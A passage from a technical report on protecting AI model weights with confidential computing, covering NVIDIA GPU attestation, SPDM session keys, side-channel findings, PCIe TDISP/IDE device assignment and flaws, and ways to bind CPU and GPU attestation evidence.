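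NVIDIA offers a packaged product, Trust Outpost, that organisations run on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for large deployments, isolated networks and sites with strict rules about where data may go. It caches RIMs and OCSP data, and customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. One version of NVIDIA's comparison of options rates its network dependency as "Low" and another as "None". "Low" seems more plausible if the site wants current revocation data, since somebody has to bring in new OCSP responses before the old ones expire.

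When the reference data expires, the verifier can either refuse to approve the GPU or approve it without the missing check. Under the acceptance tests in NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for deploying proprietary models (*Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*), expired or missing reference data must make attestation fail before any key is released. The model owner should insist on the same rule because the operator controls the guest's network. If the verifier approved the GPU without a response, the operator could hide a revocation by blocking the request. Refusing lets the operator prevent the model from starting, but denial of service is outside the threat model.

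The same architecture lets operators replace a failed virtual machine in an emergency, but NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* rules out using emergency access to obtain unencrypted keys. If the replacement changes anything the CPU measures, the key stays locked until someone reviews and registers the new measurement. An outage of the attestation services therefore mainly blocks restarts and new machines. A guest that already has its key can keep running, unless the owner requires it to attest again periodically.

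In every arrangement below, the model owner also has to trust the GPU's hardware and the CPU quote that identifies the software collecting the evidence.

| Arrangement | Who signs the GPU result | Whose checking the owner trusts | Network access | If a service is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local verifier in the guest | No independent party | The guest's, if the CPU quote covers the verifier, its settings and its root certificate | Guest to NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services, or to a cache | An NRAS outage has no effect; without RIM or OCSP data, the check fails once the cache expires |
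| NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's | Guest, or a proxy, to NRAS | No token |
| Intel Trust Authority, forwarding to NRAS | Intel, after checking NVIDIA's token | NVIDIA's for the GPU, and Intel's for passing on the result | Client to Intel, and Intel to NRAS | No token if either service is down |
| Intel Trust Authority, checking the GPU itself | Intel | Intel's | Client to Intel, and Intel to NVIDIA for RIMs and revocation status | Doesn't need NRAS to judge the evidence, but still needs NVIDIA's data |
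| Trustee run by the model owner, default mode | NVIDIA; Trustee then decides whether to release the key | NVIDIA's for the GPU, and the owner's own for the rest | Guest to Trustee, and Trustee to NRAS | No key release |
| Trustee run by the model owner, local mode | Nobody needs to, since the owner does the checking | The owner's own | Guest to Trustee only | NVIDIA outages have no effect, but Trustee can't look up new revocations |

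## What ties the attested GPU to the connection the VM actually uses?

A valid GPU report establishes that some GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. The model owner also needs to know that this GPU is the one that will decrypt the weights. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the weights travel over an encrypted session that the driver and the GPU set up when the driver loads, before anyone requests a report. The GPU signs the set-up messages and later signs the report, but the report contains nothing that identifies the session, so only software in the guest can connect the report to the session.

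### Bounce buffers

Neither the host nor devices can access a confidential VM's private memory, so the GPU can't fetch the weights from it. Most of the GPU's own memory is also closed to outside access. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, gives 90% as an example of the share that confidential mode can set aside as a protected region. The guest and the GPU therefore exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary system memory that the host can also access.

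The guest leaves the encrypted weights there. One of the GPU's copy engines, the hardware units that move data, then fetches the weights, checks and decrypts them, and writes them into the protected region. Results return by the same route in reverse. The host can copy or damage the ciphertext but can't decrypt it.

Part of this account is inferred, because the CUDA driver, which handles the weights, is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could watch NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver directly, but they had to work out the CUDA driver's behaviour from the keys it requested and its calls to OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

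Blackwell GPUs use the same design for now. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list a bounce buffer for single-GPU use on Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. Gu and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that the bounce buffer was still the only mechanism for Hopper and Blackwell as of NVIDIA's driver 590. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe direct access, which uses TDISP and hardware link encryption instead of a bounce buffer.

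### The key exchange

The driver and the GPU agree on keys through SPDM, which DMTF's *DSP0274 1.3.2* defines. The GPU's end is in its system processor (GSP), a controller that manages the rest of the chip. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a file in the open-source driver, shows the order of events on the guest's side. Combined with the standard's rules for a key exchange, it gives this sequence:

1. The driver and the GPU agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. The driver stops if the result isn't what it expects.
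2. The driver fetches the GPU's certificate chain.
3. The driver sends a random value and a new Diffie-Hellman public value.
4. The GPU replies with its own random value and public value, and signs the exchange.
5. Each side computes the same shared secret and sends a keyed checksum of the conversation, which confirms that both have the same secret and saw the same messages.
6. The driver exports a master secret from the session and erases the SPDM library's copy. It can do this only once per session.

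The signature in step 4 covers everything up to that point:

signature = Sign(GPU's private key, Hash(negotiation ‖ certificate chain ‖ driver's message ‖ GPU's message)).

If the operator sits between the driver and the GPU and swaps the GPU's public value for its own, the driver's record of the exchange will differ from the one the GPU signed, and the signature check will fail. Replaying an old signature also fails, because the driver's random value and public value are new each time.

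The driver requests the certificate in the GPU's default slot, and the GPU signs with the matching private key. On the H100, the last certificate in the chain is the attestation certificate, so the signing key should be the attestation key, which also signs the GPU report.

SPDM also allows sessions that start from a pre-shared key, a secret that both sides already have. Such a session involves no certificate or device signature, so it would give the guest nothing to compare with the report. NVIDIA's driver sets the limit for these sessions to zero and allows one Diffie-Hellman session. With Diffie-Hellman, an operator who recorded the ciphertext and later extracted the GPU's signing key still couldn't decrypt the recording, because that key is used only for signing.

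SPDM lets the driver request a hash of the device's measurements inside the signed key-exchange reply, which would put the GPU's state and the session under a single signature. NVIDIA's code explicitly requests no such hash. The hash would have been incomplete anyway, because according to Gu and colleagues the session starts before the GPU launches its main resource-management firmware. A report requested later can cover that firmware, but it is a separate signed statement.

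The attestation key makes up for some of this. The GPU derives it partly from measured firmware, so a valid signature on the key exchange also provides some evidence about the firmware that was running. The signature doesn't provide evidence about the rest of the settings in the report.

### One secret, 44 keys

The driver doesn't encrypt everything with the master secret. It uses a standard function called HKDF to derive a separate key for each purpose:

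traffic key = HKDF(master secret, key ID).

CENSUS mapped the store where the H100's driver keeps these keys. The store has 18 key spaces, one for each part of the GPU that needs its own keys. Together they contain 112 slots, of which the driver uses 44.

| Part of the GPU | Key spaces | Slots | In use | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | 1 | 10 | 6 | Driver commands and replies, small memory transfers, memory-fault reports |
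| SEC2 security processor | 1 | 6 | 6 | Commands that start work or wipe memory |
| Copy engines | 16 | 96 | 32 | Bulk data, including the weights |

Only eight of the 16 copy-engine key spaces are active. Each has four keys, because the guest's kernel and its ordinary programs each get one key for sending and another for receiving. Using a different key for each direction prevents the host from sending the guest's own ciphertext back as if it came from the GPU.

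CENSUS found no pre-shared keys in this derivation either. Its report describes the key hierarchy as rooted in SPDM in one place and as starting from a root embedded in the hardware in another. The SPDM description fits the other evidence better, since the driver's code exports a secret from the SPDM session and Gu and colleagues traced the keys that CUDA uses back to that secret.

Keys also change during a session. NVIDIA's management library defines minimum and maximum thresholds for key rotation. It expresses them as an "attacker advantage" because encrypting more data under one key gradually helps an attacker. CENSUS found counters in the SEC2 and copy-engine slots that go up with each key update.

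These keys cover traffic between the guest and a GPU, but not necessarily traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. Gu and colleagues note that it encrypts data on PCIe but leaves the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. A model owner who needs several Hopper GPUs therefore gets a weaker guarantee than in the running example.

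### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues looked for information that leaks despite the encryption and found that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it."

Their clearest example is the queue that carries commands from the driver to the GSP. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves the headers, the queue pointers and a table of memory addresses in plaintext. An attacker first has to find that table in the guest's memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so the researchers could easily find it by searching at 4,096-byte intervals for a location that contained its own address. They then followed the other entries to the command headers. The headers include a count of the elements in each command, and Gu and colleagues write that a count above one reveals the type of command with high accuracy.

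They also timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one confidential VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host watching the queue could learn something about a transfer's size. The team recommends encrypting the queue's metadata and either making these operations take constant time or adding random noise.

The host might be able to interfere as well as watch. According to the revised paper, an attacker could change the queue's read and write pointers, which might reorder, repeat or skip commands. The 2025 version treats similar tampering with the SEC2 channel's unprotected pointers as denial of service, because SEC2 would still reject forged commands, but the revision says that it could "partially undermine execution integrity." Neither version demonstrates an attack that changes the result of a computation.

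Of the about 4.2 million locations in the H100 register scan described earlier, 1,042 were readable and held nonzero values. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, and the researchers asked it to explain what the exposed ones do and why the host needs them.

Gu and colleagues reported all of this to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply from the company. They noticed one improvement in newer drivers, which use separate keys for wiping memory, whereas older drivers reused a general SEC2 key. They don't attribute the change to their report.

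None of these experiments gave the host a session key or made the driver accept a different GPU. The model owner loses some privacy about what the guest is doing and when, but the weights stay encrypted.

### A report from GPU A and a session with GPU B

Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) divide device attestation into identifying the device, establishing its state, and protecting the link to it. A system can do each of these correctly but with different devices. The model owner therefore needs to know whether anything proves that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of the session.

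Suppose the operator has a genuine H100, GPU A, but connects the guest to something else, GPU B. B could be a real GPU with outdated firmware, but assume the harder case, in which it is a program on the host that imitates a GPU and passes any weights it receives to the operator. The operator can try this in several ways.

It can have B present A's certificates during the key exchange. This fails because B doesn't have A's private key, so its signature won't match A's certificate.

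It can have B forward the whole exchange to A. The signature is then valid, but the driver shares its keys with A, and B only relays ciphertext that it can't read. The weights end up in the GPU that signed the report, though perhaps not in the server the owner expects.

In the dangerous version, a splice, B uses certificates it generated itself for the key exchange. When the guest requests a report, the operator supplies A's report and certificates. The session is valid under B's key and the report under A's, so if nothing compares the two keys, the guest encrypts the weights for B.

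Software in the guest could catch this by checking that the public key in the attestation certificate the driver received during the key exchange matches the public key that verifies the report. Comparing the device identity certificates isn't enough unless somebody has also checked the full chain from the session. Certificates are public, so B could put A's real identity certificate in its chain and add a forged attestation certificate below it.

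It is harder to tell whether NVIDIA's software makes this comparison. The driver replaces the SPDM library's certificate-chain check with a function that always returns "true", so B's invented chain would pass it. In a comment, NVIDIA explains that the "verifier is responsible for verifying the certificate chain." According to another comment, the driver validates the certificates when it fetches them, but the file leaves this to a routine written for each GPU model.

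Some evidence suggests that the comparison happens anyway. The driver has a single place to store the GPU's attestation certificates. If it gives the verifier the chain stored from the session, B's invented certificates won't validate against NVIDIA's root, and A's report won't verify under B's key. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user also describes the driver requesting the report through the same SPDM library that sets up the session. That library normally checks signed measurements against the certificate it already holds for the device.

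So the splice probably fails against an unmodified driver, but *SPDM Object Module* doesn't establish this and contains no explicit comparison. NVIDIA's verifier can't make the comparison by itself, because none of its five checks involves the session. An owner who wants to rely on the comparison should get NVIDIA to confirm that it happens or have the guest's own measured software perform it.

The owner also cannot solve the problem by choosing a particular nonce. The guest could put a hash of its session with B in the nonce field of the report request, but A will sign any nonce. Its signature would show that A had received the hash, not that A had taken part in the session.

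### Why the link depends on the guest

The model owner sees the CPU quote, the GPU report and their certificates. It never sees the key exchange. It has to infer that the weights will go to the attested GPU, and the inference has five premises:

1. The CPU quote identifies the kernel driver, directly or through something that checks it. This fails if the guest loads the driver from a disk that nobody measured.
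2. All the guest software that handles session keys keeps them secret. This fails if an attacker can alter any of that software, including parts outside the kernel.
3. The GPU that signed the key exchange also signed the report. This fails in the splice, and it can fail by accident in a guest with several GPUs, if the collector gets a report from one and the application sends the weights to another.
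4. The session is still the same one when the weights move. This fails if the operator detaches or resets the GPU after attestation and the guest opens a new session without requesting a new report.
5. Only the GPU has its attestation key. If somebody extracted the key, an imitation GPU could sign both the exchange and the report, and even a comparison of the two public keys would succeed.

The premise about the driver is the easiest to overlook, because NVIDIA publishes reference values labelled "driver". In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a forum user assumed that these were hashes of the kernel driver, then compiled and loaded a modified driver, and verification still passed. A reply explained that the values cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." This agrees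 with CENSUS's finding, described earlier.

The CPU quote can cover the driver through dm-verity. To do this, whoever builds the guest image computes a tree of hashes over the disk and puts the top hash somewhere the quote covers, such as the kernel's command line. The kernel then returns an error for any altered block it tries to read. CENSUS also suggests Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which can record a hash of each file as the system loads it. Recording alone doesn't stop a modified driver from running, so somebody has to check the log before releasing the key, and the log must be anchored in the CPU's evidence, such as in one of TDX's runtime registers.

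Even with a verified disk, an administrator with full privileges could place a modified driver in temporary memory and load it from there, where dm-verity wouldn't check it. So the measured kernel also has to reject drivers that the image's builder hasn't approved.

The premise about session keys depends on more of the guest than the kernel. Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver passes some of the keys to the CUDA driver, which runs as part of an ordinary program. They could observe those keys by making a CUDA program load their altered copy of OpenSSL. They controlled the guest, so this research method did not break the system's protection, but anyone who can change the libraries that the model-serving program loads could do the same. If those libraries arrive in a container after boot, the owner needs evidence about the container as well as the base image.

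Timing is mostly up to the guest. Gu and colleagues explain that if the operator moves the GPU to another virtual machine, a reset deletes the old session keys and wipes the GPU's memory. This protects weights already on the GPU, but not weights the guest later sends to a replacement. The guest should therefore treat any new session as unattested and withhold the weights until it has a new report.

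The owner has to rely on the guest to connect the two pieces of hardware evidence. A stronger link between the report and the session wouldn't protect an owner whose guest is compromised, because the guest handles the decrypted weights anyway. Relying on the guest for this link does add to the software that has to be measured, including a large kernel driver and the CUDA libraries.

A different report format could let the owner verify the connection without depending on a check hidden in the driver. The GPU itself would have to add an identifier for the current session to its signed report, and the guest would put the same identifier in the CPU quote so the owner could compare them. The owner would still need a measured guest to use only that session. The published accounts of the H100's report list no such identifier.

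## What do the PCIe device-assignment protocols add?

On a Hopper GPU, the model owner must trust the NVIDIA driver and the CUDA libraries inside the guest to set up the encrypted session and keep its keys secret. Newer standards for PCIe devices move most of this work into trusted firmware and hardware at each end of the link. They also let the GPU read the guest's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer.

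### Three standards and two security managers

SPDM, which NVIDIA's driver already uses, authenticates the GPU and sets up an encrypted channel for control messages. PCIe IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic on the link in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) sets the rules for locking a device's configuration and admitting the device to a confidential VM. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, introduced TDISP as an optional extension after almost two years of work, according to *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023).

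TDISP needs a trusted manager at each end of the link. On the host, this is the TEE Security Manager (TSM). In TDX Connect, Intel's version of the technology, the TDX module acts as the TSM (Intel, 2025). This software already isolates guests from the hypervisor. On the GPU, the manager is the Device Security Manager (DSM), which reports the GPU's identity and measurements, locks its configuration and tracks its state.

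The two managers must communicate through the hypervisor, which copies their messages to and from a mailbox on the GPU. Once they have set up an SPDM session, the hypervisor carries only ciphertext, though it can still deny service by dropping messages.

The managers then use the SPDM session to set up the IDE keys. IDE can work from port to port, in which case any switch between the CPU and the GPU sees the decrypted traffic, or from end to end, in what the standard calls a selective stream. Intel uses selective streams so that the guest doesn't have to trust the switches. Each stage of protection rests on the one before it:

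GPU's certificates → SPDM session → IDE keys → encrypted memory traffic.

The guest never handles any of these keys.

### Taking a GPU from unlocked to running

Suppose the model owner's guest runs on an Intel server with a GPU that supports TDISP. The hypervisor first asks the TDX module to connect to the GPU. The module and the DSM carry out an SPDM key exchange much like the one NVIDIA's driver runs on Hopper, and the module then requests the GPU's measurements. It puts the GPU's certificates and signed measurements into one data structure, keeps a SHA-384 hash of it, and gives the structure to the hypervisor to store. The module and the hypervisor then set up the IDE stream.

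The structure includes the whole signed exchange about the measurements, not just their values, so a remote verifier can check the GPU's signature itself. Intel also considers attacks inside the device. The component that runs the SPDM session may be separate from the one that takes the measurements and holds the signing key. In that case, an attacker who compromised the session component could make up measurements but couldn't sign them.

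The GPU is now in the unlocked state (CONFIG_UNLOCKED). The hypervisor can configure it freely and attaches it to the guest as an ordinary, untrusted device, which lets the guest discover that the GPU supports TDISP. The GPU should not hold secrets yet, and it rejects protected memory requests from the guest.

To use the GPU for confidential work, the guest requests that the hypervisor bind the GPU to it. The hypervisor calls the TDX module, which sends the DSM a lock request. The DSM confirms that the GPU's configuration meets its security requirements, freezes the configuration and moves the GPU to the CONFIG_LOCKED state. The module then obtains an interface report describing the frozen configuration, including the address ranges through which the guest will control the GPU. It keeps a hash of this report too. The hypervisor also prepares the memory mappings between the guest and the GPU,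 but they stay inactive for now.

The guest receives the GPU's attestation data and the interface report from the hypervisor, which it doesn't trust. It has four things to do before it accepts the GPU:

1. It hashes both items and gives the hashes to the TDX module, which compares them with its own. If they differ, the hypervisor has changed or replaced something.
2. It checks the GPU's certificates back to the manufacturer's root and the measurements against reference values, perhaps with the help of a remote verifier.
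3. It reads the interface report and confirms that the configuration is safe.
4. It accepts the memory mappings, which makes them active.

The TDX module only compares hashes. It doesn't check whether the GPU is a model the owner wants or whether its firmware is out of date. Intel's published specification makes attestation the responsibility of "the tenant [or is it VMM?]", an unresolved editor's note about whether the hypervisor (VMM) should do it instead. It has to be the tenant, because the hypervisor belongs to the operator and the rest of the specification assigns the checks to the guest.

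The measurements may also be old, because the hypervisor can give the same stored data to every guest that uses the GPU and may have connected the GPU long before this guest booted. To get current evidence, a guest sends a nonce, and the GPU signs new measurements together with it. The model owner could supply that nonce.

To start the GPU, the guest tells the TDX module that it is ready, then asks the hypervisor to issue the start command. The module sends the start message to the DSM, and the GPU enters the running state (RUN). The hypervisor can't bring the GPU into the guest's trusted boundary on its own, because the module doesn't activate the mappings until the guest accepts them.

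The GPU enters the error state (ERROR) if somebody changes its locked configuration or the DSM detects another security violation. The hypervisor could trigger this by trying to move the address range at which the GPU's memory appears. In the error state, the GPU must not expose the guest's data, and it again rejects protected requests. To recover, the guest asks the hypervisor to unbind and rebind the GPU, which must then pass through the locked state and its checks a second time. Intel lets each device maker decide how a guest finds out about an error.

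The hypervisor can unbind a GPU at any time, for maintenance or to give it to another customer. The TDX module then sends a stop message, and the DSM makes sure outstanding traffic has finished. Intel warns guests that request an unbind not to rely on the hypervisor to complete it. The guest should check the GPU's state through the TDX module before reusing memory, because the GPU might still be able to access it.

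### The T-bit and direct access to private memory

A running GPU can fetch the weights by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without a CPU core copying the data. The GPU sends its request over the IDE stream with a marker, the T-bit, set to 1. The CPU's PCIe port decrypts and authenticates the request, then passes the request and its T-bit to the IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory each device can access.

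The IOMMU uses two sets of tables. If the T-bit is 0, it uses tables that the hypervisor manages, which can't give a device access to private memory. If the T-bit is 1, it uses tables that only the TDX module can write. Once the guest has accepted the GPU, the module links these trusted tables to the page tables that translate the guest's private memory addresses. The GPU and the guest's CPU cores then reach the same physical page at a given address, so the hypervisor can't redirect the GPU to a different page.

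The T-bit alone wouldn't protect anything, since any device could set it. An imitation GPU that sets it doesn't have the IDE keys, so the CPU's port would reject its packets. A genuine GPU that the guest hasn't accepted has the keys but no active mapping in the trusted tables. The guest's requests to the GPU also carry the T-bit, so the GPU can distinguish them from the host's.

Some PCIe devices can store address translations on the device through Address Translation Services. The TDX module may allow this for devices integrated with the processor, but Intel writes that the module might refuse it for external devices without a suitable access control.

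Direct access makes accepting the wrong GPU more harmful. With a bounce buffer, a GPU receives only what guest software sends it. An accepted TDISP device can access the same private memory as the guest, so unless something restricts it further, a malicious one could also search that memory for the model's decryption key or the keys for the guest's network connections.

### What the hardware enforces and what the guest still decides

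| | Bounce buffer on Hopper | TDISP with IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the key exchange with the GPU | NVIDIA's driver in the guest | The TSM on the host |
| What encrypts the weights on their way to the GPU | Software in the guest | PCIe hardware in the CPU |
| Where the GPU fetches the weights | Shared memory, as ciphertext | The guest's private memory |
| What ties the evidence to the connection | The driver's handling of certificates | Hashes that the TSM recorded when it set up the connection and locked the GPU |
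| Who decides whether to trust the GPU | The guest | The guest |

These changes make it much harder to pair an imitation GPU's session with a genuine H100's report. With TDX Connect, the TDX module records a hash of the imitation's evidence when it connects to the device. If the hypervisor then gives the guest the H100's evidence, its hash won't match the recorded one, and if it gives the guest the imitation's evidence, the certificates won't trace back to NVIDIA. The guest must perform both checks, but it no longer has to rely on an undocumented step in NVIDIA's driver.

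The operator also can't swap the GPU after attestation without the guest detecting it. A replacement GPU would need its own connection, and the guest would have to accept the new GPU before it could reach private memory.

The model owner still needs a CPU quote that covers the guest's software. Attackers who altered the CUDA libraries couldn't steal the IDE keys, but they could read the weights in the guest's private memory.

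The guest also doesn't have to use TDISP. The GPU starts as an ordinary shared device, and the guest can leave it that way. The hardware would then keep the GPU out of private memory, but carelessly written guest software could copy the weights into shared memory unencrypted. The owner has to know that the guest's start-up code would not do this.

Direct access could also hide some of what Gu and colleagues found leaking from the H100, such as the command queue's headers and pointers. The driver could move these to private memory, though that would be up to NVIDIA. Someone probing the link could still see when traffic flows and how much.

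Direct access should also be faster, because the PCIe hardware encrypts the weights in transit and the guest no longer has to encrypt them in software and copy them to shared memory. Intel presents TDX Connect partly as a way to improve I/O performance, while AMD writes more cautiously that direct interaction in private memory "can lead to I/O performance improvements."

The gain depends on how much data crosses the link. If the model fits in the GPU's memory, the weights cross once and the main benefit is a shorter loading time. A workload that keeps moving data between CPU and GPU memory should gain more.

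### Three flaws in PCIe IDE

On December 9, 2025, the industry disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification. The Hacker News (2025) credits their discovery to four Intel employees. Because the flaws are in the standard, they can affect any company that followed it. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes all three to insufficient guidance for hardware builders.

- **Forbidden IDE Reordering** (CVE-2025-9612): an attacker may be able to replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection, so that the receiver processes stale data.
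- **Completion Timeout Redirection** (CVE-2025-9613): each request for data has a tag that matches it to its reply. If a request times out and the hardware reuses its tag too soon, a reply could reach the wrong security context, such as another guest.
- **Delayed Posted Redirection** (CVE-2025-9614): when a device moves from one guest to another, a delayed write from the old guest may take effect in the new one.

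The last of these matters most to a cloud operator that rents the same GPU to successive customers, because it undermines the separation that unbinding is supposed to provide.

All three have a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the machine. In a security advisory, Intel (2025) describes the attacker as a "system software adversary" with a privileged account. The operator in the running example already has that access, so this requirement doesn't protect the model owner. But the attacks are also complex, and no published description involves recovering an IDE key.

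PCI-SIG responded with a draft change to the standard. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), the change will go into versions 6.5 and 7.1, and makers of PCIe 5 systems can use it too. The center advises manufacturers to apply a related correction to PCIe 6.0 and users to install firmware updates. Operating systems may not notice these faults, so a guest can't count on detecting them while it runs. The model owner would have to require CPU and GPU firmware versions that include the fixes.

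Intel listed Xeon 6 processors with P-cores, its faster type of core, as affected and published guidance for each flaw. AMD said its EPYC 9005 processors may be affected. The center's list marks NVIDIA as not affected but doesn't explain why. The bounce-buffer sessions on Hopper don't depend on IDE for secrecy or integrity.

### What is available in late 2026

The Intel, AMD and Arm versions of trusted device assignment use the same PCIe standards but put the host-side manager in different places. Intel's manager is the TDX module, software that runs on the main processor. Other platforms use firmware on a separate device, according to a patch description quoted in the mailing-list thread *Re: [PATCH v2 15/31] coco/tdx-host*. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, does this, using the security processor that signs AMD's attestation reports as the manager.

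Intel's Xeon 6 processors have the hardware for TDX Connect, but the software has taken longer. In its December 2025 advisory, Intel still expected the first production release to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. According to its documentation page, Intel posted a new draft for a "simplified" TDX Connect architecture for community review in September 2026, so some of the commands behind the steps described above may change.

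Linux support is arriving in stages. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four:

1. The host encrypts the PCIe link.
2. The host and guest can lock and accept a device, and the guest can read its interface report.
3. The guest and device can access each other's protected memory.
4. The guest can obtain the device's certificates and measurements.

Linux kernel 6.19, released in February 2026, contains the shared framework and link encryption for AMD's SEV-TIO. *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* leaves the full process of assigning a device to a confidential VM to later work. It says that, for now, link encryption may protect against interposers that capture unencrypted PCIe traffic. This encryption does little against a hostile operator, however, because the guest has no part in it.

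Kardashevskiy posted AMD's patches for the second stage the same month. Intel was further behind. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, posted patches that cover only link encryption and called the plan to get them into Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". Reviewers were still commenting on that version in July, which suggests that the patches missed that release.

The order of the four stages is awkward for attestation. Kernels with the second and third stages but not the fourth would let a guest accept a GPU and give it access to the guest's memory before Linux offers a common way to read the GPU's certificates and measurements. Cloud companies can add the missing parts to their own kernels, but the model owner would then have to review and measure those additions.

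Arm's version is part of its Confidential Compute Architecture. Kumar K.V (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 00/38] ARM CCA Device Assignment support*, posted Linux patches as a request for comments, an early stage when developers seek opinions on a design. The patches follow an alpha version of Arm's specification, and Kumar K.V planned to replace part of the mechanism once Arm updated the specification.

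GPUs are also part of the problem, since Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the bounce buffer when Gu and colleagues last checked. A cloud service can offer direct access only if the processor, the TSM, both kernels, the GPU's firmware and its driver all support it. A model owner who rents a GPU in late 2026 should assume that it uses a bounce buffer unless the evidence includes a TDISP interface report.

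### A standard token for device evidence

The guest can check the GPU through its TSM, but the model owner is remote and needs the evidence in a format its own verifier can read. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a common format, the Device Assignment Token. It builds on the Entity Attestation Token, which NVIDIA's remote service also uses. The IETF's remote attestation working group adopted the draft as draft-ietf-rats-eat-da after a call for adoption set to end on September 11 (Smith, 2026, *Call for adoption*).

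In the June 2026 version, a token contains a format identifier, a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes, and one entry for each device. An entry for a GPU that supports SPDM can include:

- up to 239 measurements, each labelled by type, such as firmware or hardware configuration
- the GPU's certificate chains
- the GPU's signed answer to a challenge
- the TDISP interface report, with the GPU's address ranges and configuration flags
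- the SPDM version, capabilities and algorithms that the two sides agreed on.

A token must include the measurements or the certificates, but everything else is optional, even the GPU's signature on its measurements. A token can therefore follow the format and still prove very little, so the model owner's policy has to state which parts it requires.

The token names each device after its certificate. The draft's example, `spdm:ACME:WIDGET:0123456789`, gives a manufacturer, a product and a serial number. This works well for a whole GPU, but it may not distinguish between two interfaces that a guest uses on the same card. In Intel's design, all of a card's interfaces share one SPDM session, so they would presumably share a certificate and have the same name.

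The token has no field for the TDISP state. A verifier has to infer it from the interface report, which software can obtain only when the GPU is locked or running. The report's presence doesn't show which of those two states the GPU was in, so it doesn't prove that the guest accepted the GPU.

The draft also allows entries for older devices that can't attest. These entries need only a manufacturer code and a device code, which the device doesn't sign, and the software that builds the token can choose any name after the prefix `legacy-pcie:`. A model owner that wants a confidential GPU should reject any GPU listed this way.

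Serial numbers and detailed measurements also reduce privacy. Poirier and colleagues warn that anyone who sees the tokens could track a workload across restarts and between machines.

A program in the guest, the "lead attester", would normally assemble the token. It passes the verifier's nonce to each device, collects the answers and signs the combined result. That result can go inside a larger token for the whole platform. The model owner can check the GPU's own signature on the measurements if the token includes it. The interface report has no such signature in this format, because the GPU sends it over the encrypted session with the TSM, so the owner relies on the lead attester to check the report and pass it on unchanged.

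## How can CPU and GPU evidence be bound together?

A standard token can carry the CPU quote and the GPU report together, but someone could still put an unrelated quote and report in it. To rule this out, the model owner needs one of them to contain a value that depends on the other, or at least needs both to contain the same value. The guest has to supply that value while collecting the evidence, because nobody can add it after the chips have signed.

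The guest controls one field in each statement, a 32-byte nonce in the GPU report and 64 bytes of report data in the CPU quote. It can use these fields in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

### Two separate reports

The guest can send a CPU quote and a GPU report that share nothing. A user who follows Google Cloud's attestation guide as written gets this result, because the guide uses separate tools for the two chips and has the user generate a random nonce for the GPU alone.

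If both reports pass, the owner knows that a genuine guest with the expected measurements and a genuine GPU with approved firmware exist, but not that the GPU is attached to that guest. Anyone who handles the evidence on its way to the owner could replace the GPU report with one from another card.

In EnclaveX, the guest submits both reports to one service, but Schambach and colleagues don't describe any value that links them. Receiving both in the same exchange provides some assurance that they belong together, but an auditor who later got only the two files couldn't tell whether they did.

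### One nonce for both chips

The owner can send one 32-byte nonce, which the guest passes to the GPU and also places in the CPU quote's report data. If both copies match the nonce the owner sent, the owner knows that both chips signed after the nonce was created and that whoever requested each report knew the nonce. This prevents an operator from pairing a new quote with an old GPU report.

The operator can still forward the nonce to another GPU, because the nonce usually reaches the guest before the owner has a connection they can trust.

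Intel's composite method appears to use a shared nonce. In its sample code, the client passes the verifier's nonce to the GPU. The guest's data in a sample result consists of a nonce and a public key, with no hash of the GPU evidence. The Go version of the client has a function that, according to Intel's documentation, gets evidence from a remote GPU. That evidence would match the nonce just as well as evidence from a GPU in the same server.

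*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a draft format for attestation results that distinguishes a shared nonce from binding by giving each its own field. The binding field can be "true", "false" or "unknown".

### A hash of the GPU evidence in the CPU quote

A stronger method is to collect the GPU report first and then put a hash of it in the CPU quote. The report itself is too large for the quote's 64-byte field. It contains 64 measurement records, and their hashes alone would take up 2,048 bytes even at 32 bytes each.

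Suppose the model owner's guest works with these four items:

- **N**, the owner's 32-byte nonce
- **R**, the GPU report, which the guest reduces to 32 bytes with SHA-256
- **C**, a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the GPU's certificate chain
- **K**, a 32-byte public key, whose private half stays in the guest's memory.

The guest generates the key pair and requests R from the GPU with N as the nonce. It then computes

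report data = SHA-512(N ‖ SHA-256(R) ‖ C ‖ K).

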